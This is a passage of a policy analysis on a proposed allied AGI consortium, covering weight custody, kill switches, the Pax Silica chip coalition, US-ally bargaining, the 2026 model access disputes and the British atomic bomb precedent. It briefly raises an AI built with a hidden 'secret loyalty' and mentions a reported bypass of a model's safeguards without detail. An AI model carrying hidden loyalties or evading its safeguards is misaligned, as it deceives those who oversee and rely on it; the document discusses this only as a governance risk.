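### If the United States seized the project

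If an American president ordered officials to take over the data centres on US soil, the order might have some legal basis. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets the executive control the distribution of essential materials and compel companies to accept defence contracts, though experts dispute how far this extends to AI. The contractors could do little to resist. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) points out that a government can monitor a company and take control of it by force.

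The split key would protect any model in storage at the time. A model in use is much harder to protect, because the chips need the weights unencrypted, and computing directly on encrypted weights is far too slow for models of this size. Some processors can hide data from a data centre's operator, but here the attacker would be a government with physical possession of the machines and legal power over the American firm that designed them. The weights would therefore be most exposed just after the project had built AGI and started to run it, which is when MacAskill expects the temptation to be greatest.

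A kill switch might stop the machines before the host state's officials could copy the weights, but the host controls the building, the power supply and the cables, so it could cut the connection before the signal arrived. Engineers could instead design the chips to stop running without regular permission from the founders. Cutting the cable would then shut them down, but so would an ordinary network failure, and the host might eventually find a way to modify the chips. Neither design would recover weights that officials had already copied, and the government could still use the many AI chips in American commercial data centres.

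Finnveden's version would give the allies less protection against a seizure. If they destroyed the processors abroad, the US would still have the half on its own soil. Training a new model would then take about twice as long, but a finished model could keep running.

Even if the allies shut down every data centre and withheld their parts of the key, the US would probably still have the code, the training data and engineers who knew how to use them, so it could train the model again. The safeguards would then have delayed it by about the length of a training run. This delay would be useful if the allies could use it to, for example, cut off supplies to American chipmakers. But if the US government waited until AGI was running and then copied the weights, there might be no delay. Forethought's study of Intelsat leaves open whether members could enforce their commitments once one of them had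 a decisive advantage.

### Does a coalition restrain its strongest member?

MacAskill defended the idea of a coalition in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview with Wiblin (2026). He argued that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during the transition to superintelligence, but that all the members of a coalition are unlikely to do so, even if there are only five.

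The argument is weaker than it first appears. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five countries independently had a 10% chance of becoming authoritarian. The chance that all five did so would be 1 in 100,000, but the chance that the US did so would still be 10%, and the US would have most of the votes and half the computing capacity. More democratic members would help only if they could stop the US, which would depend on the founders' condition and the physical safeguards. *AGI and World Government* also cites a survey in which 31% of people in the countries most likely to take part approved of government by a strongman or the armed forces.

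MacAskill has a better argument, about the principles the members would write for the AI. Each government would want an AI that refused to help a foreign leader seize power, so they could agree on one that refused to help any leader do so. The draft treaty says that the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person. If a president seized the data centres, the AI would not cooperate, and retraining it would take time and willing engineers. This safeguard could work even if the kill switches failed. However, the allies would need their own experts to check that the developers had built what the members agreed on. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns that a single project makes it easier to hide a secret loyalty in an AI, because fewer outsiders have the skill to detect it.

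MacAskill also sees several drawbacks. Bureaucracy could let competitors catch up, or lead to mistakes that end in a loss of control over the AI. He proposes letting the US make most decisions. This would speed up the project, but each decision the allies lose also reduces their ability to restrain Washington.

A project with more governments also has more places from which secrets can leak. The 2024 paper, which considers whether Western countries should merge their AGI efforts, finds the overall effect on security unclear. A single project has fewer security systems to defend and more money to spend on them, but some of the risk grows with the number of people and buildings, and a single project may attract more serious attacks. Spreading the data centres among the founders would make it harder for the US to seize everything but give foreign spies more sites to target.

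Concentration of power is the most serious drawback. The 2024 paper concluded, with great uncertainty, that merging Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Rival developers can expose one another's misconduct, and they compete to sell the public access to advanced AI. A single project could create similar competition by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, but it could also reverse that policy, whereas competing developers must sell access to survive. The paper also raises the problem of what would stop a central project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. MacAskill's answer to this problem relies heavily on safeguards that are weakest once AGI is running.

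MacAskill himself told 80,000 Hours, which produces Wiblin's podcast, that power concentration was "the main worry" about a multinational project. He firmly prefers such a project to a US-only one, but is undecided whether it is better than regulated private development. He says in a footnote that he has become more hesitant since first writing the note. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up AI research only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment, the problem of making AI behave as intended. If he is right, there is less reason to accept the dangers of a monopoly.

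The case for the coalition depends heavily on who would otherwise build AGI. If the US government would build it alone, even weak allied influence would be an improvement, because foreign officials would see some of the work and half the chips would be abroad. If several regulated companies would build it, the project would replace competitors that already check one another with safeguards that nobody has tried at this scale. The Intelsat precedent doesn't settle the question, because controlling its satellites never gave the United States the means to overpower its partners.

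## How far do today's chip coalitions go towards such a consortium?

The United States and several allies have aligned their controls on chip technology since 2023. Their newest and largest grouping, Pax Silica, has about two dozen members, including most of the states a consortium would need. But these states have agreed on very little about how to build or govern frontier AI.

### From American controls to allied ones

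In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. It acted alone, so American toolmakers lost Chinese customers whom their Dutch and Japanese competitors could still serve. Washington spent the next few months persuading both governments to follow. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines in September. Neither government named China in its rules. No treaty connects the three sets of controls, and each government still decides for itself which sales to license.

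Washington also claims authority abroad under the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, warned that applying the rule broadly would be diplomatically risky, because if Washington put its allies under heavy restrictions, Japan and the Netherlands might delay new controls on China or even relax existing ones.

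The United States, Japan and South Korea also created a Disruptive Technology Protection Network, which they formalised in 2024 with two memoranda of intent. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, described the network's purpose as sharing information and good practice among the three countries' enforcement agencies. This helps to catch smugglers, but it does not commit the three governments to controlling the same goods. Other coalitions dealt with supply. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* lists several, including the Minerals Security Partnership, which the Biden administration launched in 2022.

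### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, published in January 2025, came closer to the design of a consortium than anything before it. The rule divided countries into three groups. A small set of close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained cut off. Each country in the large middle group could import the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of the time, between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if it signed an agreement with Washington.

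Data centre companies could exceed these caps if they met strict security and reporting standards. The most trusted cloud companies could place up to 25% of their AI chips in the middle group, with no more than 7% of their computing power in any one of its countries. The rule also covered model weights. A company that trained a model on one of the largest clusters could not store the weights in an embargoed country, and could export them only to firms headquartered in the favoured group.

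The three groups resemble the founders, the states in good standing and the excluded powers in Forethought's plan. But this was an American regulation, and the favoured allies had no vote on it. The top group left out India and Israel, which both complained, as well as Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. Officials described no way for a country to move from the middle group to the top one. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommended telling countries that they could move up, because this would give them a reason to make Washington a good offer. The same reasoning applies to a consortium that wants rivals to accept its terms.

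The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with it. A consortium that relied on American regulations could lose them just as quickly after an election.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had warned against replacing the rule with separate deals for each country, because US officials could not handle dozens of negotiations at once. The Biden administration had needed months to help broker a single deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

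### The growth of Pax Silica

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica in December 2025. Its members aim to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists the first seven signatories as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Taiwan, Canada, the EU and the OECD had guest status, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*.

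Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, and India soon afterwards. Ten more signed at a summit in Washington in June: the EU, the Netherlands, Germany, Greece, Panama, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Chile, Argentina and Kazakhstan. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at that point at 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement, and more than 12 affiliate countries took part in the summit. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August.

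The membership suits a consortium quite well. At least seven of the nine founders on Forethought's list have signed. With Taiwan's endorsement, the coalition also includes every government that controls one of the main chokepoints in lithography, memory or packaging.

### What the members have signed

Pax Silica has produced three main texts, with different signatories.

| Text | Date | Signatories | Main content |
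|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Economic cooperation across the AI supply chain |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 | Regulation that favours innovation; more trade and investment in AI |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | A common definition of technologies to protect; five proposed working groups |

None of the three is a treaty. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories "recognize", "encourage", "seek" and "endeavor", but set no deadlines and accept no specific duties. On export controls, they say only that they "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their own national policies. They mention frontier models once, in a list of technologies on which they encourage partnership.

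The AI Opportunity Statement, formally the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, is no more demanding. Its signatories support regulation that promotes investment, plan to widen access to compute, and will explore exporting AI technology together. They also want to advance both open and closed-source models. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Consortium members would have to limit large training runs and keep the most dangerous weights secret, which would be hard to combine with these aims.

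The San Francisco Declaration is more specific. The seven original signatories signed it on 15 November 2026, together with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed on two categories of assets to protect. The first is sensitive technologies, including software and know-how, whose theft or illicit transfer could give hostile actors a significant military or intelligence advantage. The weights of a frontier model would fit this description. The second is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications.

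The State Department said that the declaration gave the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it". The ten governments proposed working groups on the following subjects:

- policies that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in important parts of the economy
- cooperation on supply chains
- "safe harbours" and hubs for supply chain security
- the security and resilience of advanced AI

The San Francisco signatories created no trade bans or treaty-like obligations, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) pointed out, and any concrete measures will depend on later decisions. COCOM, the Cold War committee that O'Keefe took as a model, kept lists of goods that its members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. The signatories have so far described only the kinds of things that might go on such a list.

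The Netherlands, Germany, the EU and Taiwan were not among the ten. They may not have been invited, since the State Department called the meeting a "Founders Retreat". Still, a common control list would achieve little without the governments that license exports by ASML and TSMC.

### What is still missing

A consortium like those proposed would need shared rules on frontier training, joint funding, shared control of models, inspection, and a procedure for admitting rivals. Pax Silica has none of these in full, though it has taken small first steps on funding and inspection.

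**Training rules** face opposition from Washington. At a summit in India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, spoke of rejecting global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The administration is more open to talks with allies. A senior State Department official said that the US was discussing some issues with them and saw possible benefits in coordination, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). The administration might accept an allied consortium more readily than a UN body, because it could choose the other members.

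The members would also have trouble agreeing on rules. In June, President Trump signed an order under which developers may voluntarily give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The EU has binding rules in its AI Act, although it recently postponed the obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. To agree on common rules, either the US would have to accept obligations it has rejected at home, or the EU would have to settle for voluntary rules.

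**Joint funding** has begun on a small scale, so far with only American money. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and hoped to attract private investors and sovereign wealth funds. MacAskill's estimate for the largest training run is 4,000 times that $250 million. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of the money Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

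Supporters of Pax Silica recognise this weakness. Bean argued in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that the coalition needed concrete investments, mineral purchase agreements or money from Congress by its first anniversary in December 2026 to show that it would last. The coalition's best-known project is Fort Foundry One, a semiconductor plant planned in Israel. Such projects could make members more dependent on one another, but sharing factories and supplies would not give them a say over the AI that American companies build with the chips.

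**Shared control of models** is absent. Neither the founding declaration nor the June statement provides for owning a model together or voting on its release. The working group on security could perhaps discuss how companies should protect their model weights, but an ally that helped secure an American model would still have no right to know what the model could do or to stop its developer from using it.

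**Inspection** might grow out of a customs project. The State Department has invited bids for a system to verify shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama. The system would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records to flag suspicious cargo and speed up the rest. If the pilot succeeds, other Pax Silica members could adopt it. Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed contractor by mid-November.

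The project addresses part of the smuggling problem, but customs officers can confirm only that processors have reached the right port. To enforce a limit on training runs, inspectors would need to know how buyers then used the processors, which would require access to data centres or a way to monitor the chips remotely.

**Admission** has been quick, but the members have published no procedure for it. The declaration sets no entry test and does not specify who decides on applications. At the Hudson Institute in early 2026, Helberg said he wanted to recruit "capable partners" with unique strengths. China's hold on gallium and rare earths would make it a strong candidate by that standard, but one of the coalition's aims is to depend less on China for such materials.

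Of the earlier proposals, the Compute Suppliers' Group of Zelikow and colleagues is the closest to Pax Silica. But they named a condition that China could meet, creating a safety institute, while Pax Silica has not offered China any conditions. Pax Silica's rapid growth is weak evidence that a consortium could expand as easily, because new members have had to give up almost nothing.

### Members that are not democracies

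Amodei and Aschenbrenner both wanted democracies at the core of their coalitions, but Pax Silica has no such rule. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, monarchies without competitive national elections, both joined within two months of the launch. Bahrain, another Gulf monarchy, signed the AI Opportunity Statement, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*.

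Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, defended this approach in *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026). He called the group a "coalition of capabilities" that gives countries with little else in common a stake in one another's success. The Gulf states, for example, contribute energy and capital. Fedasiuk did not expect all the partners to share liberal values, but he wanted the democracies among them to pool resources on technology that resists censorship and repression. This would create an inner circle within the coalition. Aschenbrenner's proposal also has an inner circle, as does the one by Zelikow and colleagues.

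The Emirates are the closest Pax Silica has come to admitting a state that its leader, the US, distrusted. In 2023 the Biden administration restricted chip exports to the Gulf, partly because it feared that the chips would end up in China. Less than three years later, the Emirates signed the Pax Silica Declaration. This suggests that the US will change its mind about a country that has enough to offer. But their admission gives little indication of how the US would treat a Chinese application, because the US distrusted the Emirates as a possible channel to China rather than as a rival in their own right.

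Pax Silica's autocratic members would also make it hard for a consortium that grew out of it to reject China just for being a one-party state. Amodei's ban on AI-powered repression would be difficult to introduce now, because members that use AI to watch their own citizens would have to accept it too. Safety rules would be easier to apply to everyone, so the consortium would be more likely to ask China for limits on training than for political reform.

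### The demand to choose sides

In August 2026, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to tell the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and a competing initiative. The draft did not name China, but a US official made clear that the target was the World AI Cooperation Organization, which President Xi Jinping had launched in July. The drafters wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and called a signature on the Pax Silica Declaration "a commitment".

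The signatories had made no such commitment. The declaration does not forbid members from joining other bodies, and Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, wrote that the letter was meant to make up for the declaration not being binding. Washington would be adding a condition after the others had signed, and without a vote. A government considering a more powerful consortium would have reason to insist on a treaty that stopped the United States from doing this again.

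Kazakhstan was the immediate cause. It joined Pax Silica in June and then the Chinese organisation, and RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* described it as the only country in both. Assel Bitabar's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published by RUSI on 22 October, explains that the country needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. Kazakhstan's large reserves of minerals also give it some bargaining power, because Washington would otherwise have to buy them from China or do without.

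Reuters could not find out when the State Department would send the letter or whether officials would change it first, and it remains unclear whether they ever sent it. Kazakhstan was still in both organisations when Bitabar wrote, so if Washington did issue an ultimatum over the summer, it had not yet worked.

If the letter became policy, it would make China's later admission harder. Pressure is compatible with the proposals, since Amodei also wants to increase the disadvantages of staying outside. But he combines this with a standing offer to countries that meet the coalition's standards, and Washington has made China no such offer. Under the rule in the draft, China could join only by leaving an organisation it had just founded. The rule would also push out countries that belong to both groups, though they might be useful go-betweens if the two sides wanted to negotiate.

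## What would Washington and its allies bargain over?

The United States has little reason to share control of frontier AI unless its allies can offer or withhold something it wants. The founders would therefore have to bargain with one another over how to divide at least seven things before they could offer terms to China.

| Subject | What Washington would probably want | What the allies would probably want |
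|---|---|---|
| Votes and vetoes | A majority, with no allied veto over daily work | A veto over major decisions, including changes to the treaty |
| Data centres | Most of the capacity on US soil | Enough capacity at home to run models if the US cut them off |
| Custody of model weights | Sole custody, or a part of the key that nobody can do without | Copies of the weights, or parts of the key, in their own hands |
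| Access to the best models | The right to decide who gets them and when | The same models as American users, at the same time |
| Military use | Freedom to use the AI for its own defence | A say in its use against others, and a promise of protection |
| Revenue | Good returns for American companies and investors | Returns in proportion to what they put in, and steady orders for their chip firms |
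| Cost | Allied money for training runs | Credit for contributions in kind, such as memory and chipmaking tools |

Washington could go back on some of these promises more easily than others. Votes, access and revenue are worth something only while the US keeps to the agreement, but an ally physically holds any data centre on its own territory. An ally that distrusted Washington might therefore trade votes for data centres. Forethought's plan goes some way towards this by giving the US most of the votes but putting half the data centres abroad. On military use, the plan is meant to prevent "destructive or destabilising applications", a term the members would still have to define.

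### What each side could do alone

US companies already build frontier AI without a deal. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, against 15% for China and 5% for the EU. It forecast that US companies would spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. The allies produce much of the hardware, but they already sell it to American buyers, so Washington does not need a treaty to get it.

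A treaty could still make the US chip supply more secure. Forethought suggests that allies could promise the US priority access to scarce chips, help ASML and TSMC expand, and require suppliers to strengthen their cyberdefences. Allies could also contribute money and researchers. If the eight allied founders paid for their combined 15% share of a $1 trillion training run, the US would save $150 billion.

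How much Washington would concede for a joint project depends on what its leaders expect from AI. If they expect something as important as electricity, Forethought thinks saving money will matter most to them. If they expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, they will give up much more to secure their position. Forethought thinks a joint project is more likely if leaders expect an intelligence explosion, but that they are more likely to expect something like electricity. The allies may therefore have to bargain with an American government that sees the project mainly as a way to save money.

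### Would an ally cut off supplies?

According to Forethought, allies could threaten to withhold chips or lithography machines from the US, sell them to China instead, forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects, or close their markets to American AI. Forethought concedes that these steps are far from anything governments would do today.

In theory, the Dutch threat seems strongest because ASML has no competitor in EUV lithography. But the machines already in TSMC's factories would keep working for some time, so a ban on new ones would slow the growth of chip output without stopping it. A ban on spare parts and servicing would do more damage. The US could retaliate quickly, because ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego. The Netherlands also relies on NATO, and therefore on the US, for its defence.

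South Korea could act faster, because memory goes into AI chips late in production. If SK Hynix and Samsung stopped deliveries, AI chip output would fall sharply within a few months, once buyers had used up their stocks. But both firms use American chipmaking tools and design software, and American troops help defend South Korea against North Korea. Stopping deliveries would also drive customers to Micron, their American competitor.

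Japan has used this kind of leverage against South Korea. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it began requiring individual licences for exports of three chemicals that Korean chipmakers needed. South Korea looked for other suppliers and subsidised domestic production, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. The episode shows that a democracy will sometimes use chip supplies against a friendly country. However, Japan did not depend on South Korea for protection, as it does on the United States.

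An outright embargo on the US is therefore hard to believe in ordinary times. Forethought replies that governments might behave very differently if they thought AGI was close and feared losing all their power to whoever built it. This is reasonable, but by then the threat would be much weaker, because an embargo restricts future chips and a country within months of AGI might already have the chips it needs. The allies have the most leverage several years earlier, when their governments are least likely to feel desperate enough to use it.

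Threats smaller than an embargo on the US are more believable because they would hurt the allies less. The Netherlands and Japan can refuse to tighten their controls on China, which lets their companies keep earning money there. The Dutch government has taken roughly this position on the MATCH Act. Allies can also delay licences, or make help with new factories conditional on access to models. Washington needs their cooperation to restrain China and would struggle to compel it without harming its own chip supply. This probably gives the allies more influence than the possibility of an embargo does.

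The other two threats are weaker. A democracy can hardly stop its researchers from moving to California. Closing the European market would cost American companies a lot of revenue, but it would also deprive European businesses of the best models, which their governments want to avoid.

### Bargaining as a bloc

Forethought recommends that a small group of democracies form a coalition first and then negotiate with the US together. An ally that made a threat by itself would face retaliation alone, and Washington could look for a substitute or offer that ally's neighbour a better deal. A group that included the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea would cover several steps in chipmaking. Germany matters because ASML buys its mirrors from Zeiss and its lasers from Trumpf, both German companies.

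A bloc could also settle the terms before its members had paid for anything. For example, it could insist on the founders' veto that Forethought's draft treaty leaves out. Once each ally had invested billions and tied its chipmakers to the project, a threat to leave would be much less convincing.

In 1963, before Intelsat was founded, Western European governments set up a joint conference to negotiate with the Americans, and they won blocking votes on important matters. Pax Silica has brought together many of the right countries for a similar effort on AI, but the US already leads the group.

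The main obstacle is that the allies want different things. Japan and South Korea want American protection from nearby enemies, while New Zealand has no chip industry to bargain with. Britain has close intelligence ties with Washington and might expect better terms on its own. A bloc would need to compensate members that turned down a separate American offer, perhaps with a larger share of the data centres. It would have to do this quickly, because American companies accumulate more chips with every year of negotiation.

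### The allies' own project

The allies would bargain more confidently if they could build frontier AI themselves, and Abecassis and colleagues argue that they could. Their blueprint comes from several institutions, including the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio.

**Members.** The blueprint proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with considerable talent, data and compute but too little to stay at the frontier alone. It names no founders. Most of its examples are European, though some of its authors work in Canada and South Korea. Members could contribute money, computing capacity, data or staff, and would receive rights to the models in proportion to their contributions. Researchers would work together at a few central sites, and other data centres would share the work.

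Washington and its allies would bargain over cost. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the leading training run cost about $0.5 billion in 2025 and will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, while the cost of the leading computing cluster will rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. Each figure covers a single run or cluster, and leading laboratories may undertake several such projects a year. The blueprint gives no total budget.

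A group of rich countries could easily afford these sums, but the estimates may be much too low. The blueprint puts the figure for a training run in 2026 at $1.1 billion, but it also cites Amodei's expectation of $5–10 billion runs by then and Aschenbrenner's forecast of clusters costing hundreds of billions by 2028. Its growth rate of 2.4 times a year would put the leading run at about $38 billion in 2030, while MacAskill expects $1 trillion. Europe and its partners could compete at $38 billion if they chose to, but to reach $1 trillion they would have to raise more than three times what all US companies expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025.

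The blueprint urges rapid action but sets no dates for founding the partnership or training a model. It relies partly on five European "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 specialised chips by 2027. In November 2026, Xinhua reported that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was planning seven, for about €30 billion. Because these are still plans, the partnership cannot yet count on the chips.

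By the blueprint's figures, the G7 countries other than the US had AI compute equal to 79,000 Nvidia H100s in October 2025, while the US had 1,079,000 and China 231,000. The first five gigafactories would add at least 500,000 chips. If each matched an H100, that would be about half the American total of 2025, but the US will have added more by then. The blueprint argues that better methods can make up for some of the difference, and cites DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came close to the frontier with less money. It acknowledges that their models performed less well than the best.

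The blueprint's case on talent is also weaker than it looks. It says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the US and China. That count includes people who left those countries long ago for American laboratories, and it doesn't show how many would return. Some might return for the salary, and others because they prefer a project under democratic control.

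The most serious problem, which appears in the notes, is that the partnership would need American-designed processors and assumes that Washington would keep allowing their export. The allies' alternative to a deal with the US therefore depends on American permission. If Washington blocked exports, the allies could threaten to withhold memory or machines, but such a dispute would stop both sides from getting chips.

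Still, the project could be useful without reaching the frontier. A model six months or a year behind could keep hospitals, banks and ministries running if the US withdrew its own, so allies would have less to fear from a cut-off. They could also turn to open-weight models, which anyone may download. The blueprint notes that some of these trail the best closed models by only about three months in certain abilities, but predicts that security agencies will oppose releasing such models as they become more dangerous. An allied project would offer more lasting protection, though probably not enough to win the allies an equal share of control.

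### The access disputes of 2026

Abecassis and colleagues warned in November 2025 that countries using foreign models could lose access to them. In June 2026 every American ally lost access to two models at once. On 9 June Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only to selected users, because it could find and exploit software flaws, and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, in the United States or abroad.

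Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. It understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but argued that the technique had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

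The order treated allies and adversaries alike. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, yet British users lost access to the model along with everyone else. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, found no precedent for a licence requirement that covered every foreigner regardless of country or purpose. In three earlier opinions, the Commerce Department had advised that using software remotely did not count as an export. The order also covered transfers within a foreign country, so a copy of the model kept in an allied data centre would not have been exempt.

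The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, were meeting in France the following week. In *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*, Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) cited three diplomatic sources who said the leaders had discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. Delegates raised the idea mainly with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The EU also wanted access to the Mythos model to study its effects, and no European bank had it yet.

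Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the affair showed a need to "build out and diversify", according to Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Earlier that month, his government had announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. Washington had just cut off all its allies, but none appears to have threatened to hold back machines or memory.

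On 26 June Lutnick exempted the first trusted partners for Mythos, more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Four days later the government lifted the controls altogether. Lutnick said his department had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable was aligned with US interests, and Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release. The allies regained access through an agreement between Washington and an American company, and those that had wanted Mythos before the order were no closer to getting it. The dispute continued, mostly in private, at NATO's summit in Ankara in July, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026).

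A second dispute concerned only Britain. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to British testers before release, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The White House wanted to secure American systems first. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had withdrawn the request. The Straits Times' report of the news, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), included no comment from the White House or the companies, so it is unclear what Britain did or offered to change the decision.

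Both disputes ended within weeks, which suggests that Washington sees some value in allied access. American companies want foreign customers, and British testers may find dangers that others miss. But both times the US decided alone, and no agreement obliged it to consult anyone. The allies would have good reason to ask a consortium for a legal right to the models, though the history of the atomic bomb suggests that even a written promise might not be enough.

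### Britain and the atomic bomb

In the summer of 1941 British scientists were ahead of the Americans in research on an atomic bomb. The secret MAUD committee had concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and Britain passed its report to Washington. Roosevelt suggested a joint effort that October, but the British replied coolly because they expected to keep their lead. Within a year the American programme had overtaken theirs. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain should merge the projects while it still had something to offer. By January 1943 the Americans were restricting what they shared.

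Churchill obtained better terms in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. Besides the promises on using the bomb, the two governments agreed not to pass information to other countries without each other's consent. They set up a Combined Policy Committee with three American members, two British and one Canadian. Britain let the US president decide what postwar commercial benefits it would receive. British scientists then joined the American laboratories, including Los Alamos. In July 1945 Britain formally consented to the use of the bomb against Japan.

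Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in September 1944 to continue full cooperation after the war until both governments chose to end it. Roosevelt died the following April, and American officials could not find their copy of the agreement. President Truman signed a new promise of "full and effective" cooperation in November 1945, but his officials soon interpreted it narrowly.

Congress ended most of the sharing with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, often called the McMahon Act. It prohibited the government from giving other countries information on atomic weapons and made no exception for Britain. Most members of Congress didn't know about the Quebec Agreement, which was still secret.

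Attlee's government decided in January 1947 to build its own atomic bomb. Britain still had some leverage over the US, because the two countries jointly bought uranium from the Belgian Congo and the Americans wanted more than their half. That year, leading senators learned that the Quebec Agreement gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb. They were alarmed, and some wanted to link the matter to Marshall Plan aid. In January 1948 Britain gave up the veto and let the US have the Congo's uranium for two years. In return, it received information on a limited list of subjects that excluded weapon design. Talks about closer cooperation broke down after the February 1950 arrest of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos who had spied for the Soviet Union.

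Britain tested its first atomic bomb off the coast of Australia in October 1952, and a hydrogen bomb of more than a megaton in 1957. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which made Washington more anxious for capable allies. Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act in 1958 to let the United States exchange weapon designs with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" of its own, and only Britain qualified. The two countries signed a Mutual Defence Agreement that July, and their nuclear cooperation has continued since.

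In 1943, Britain's contribution to the atomic bomb project won it a promise of American cooperation, which lasted about as long as the Americans needed its help. In 1948, its control of scarce uranium won it only modest concessions, and it had to give up its veto over American use of the bomb to get them. Britain regained access to American weapon designs only after it had shown that it could build nuclear weapons without them. This history supports an allied project like the one in the Oxford blueprint, even if it started behind the US.

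But an allied AI project would be harder to sustain than Britain's bomb. British scientists came home from Los Alamos with much of the knowledge they needed, and a simple bomb remained a powerful deterrent even after the Americans built better ones. An AI model loses much of its value as others improve, and its developers need new American-designed chips every few years. Britain also waited twelve years after the McMahon Act for the 1958 agreement. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the allies might not have time to recover from a broken promise.

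In some ways, US allies are better placed than Britain was when the US ended nuclear cooperation in 1946. The US found other sources of uranium, but it can't easily replace ASML or the Korean memory makers. American AI companies also earn money abroad and would lobby against a long cut-off, which no one did for Britain.

A consortium would presumably also have a public treaty, so Congress would know its terms. Congress could still override them, because American courts apply a later act of Congress over an earlier treaty when the two conflict. The other members could protest, but they would have much more bargaining power if they already held working data centres and their parts of the key.

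## Could the members keep a lead long enough?

An allied consortium needs a lead because an excluded power would lose little by staying outside if it expected to match the consortium's best system within a few months. A lead would also let the members stop work on a system that looked dangerous without letting a rival overtake them. Forethought thinks that even a few months' pause could matter a great deal once AI was rapidly improving itself.

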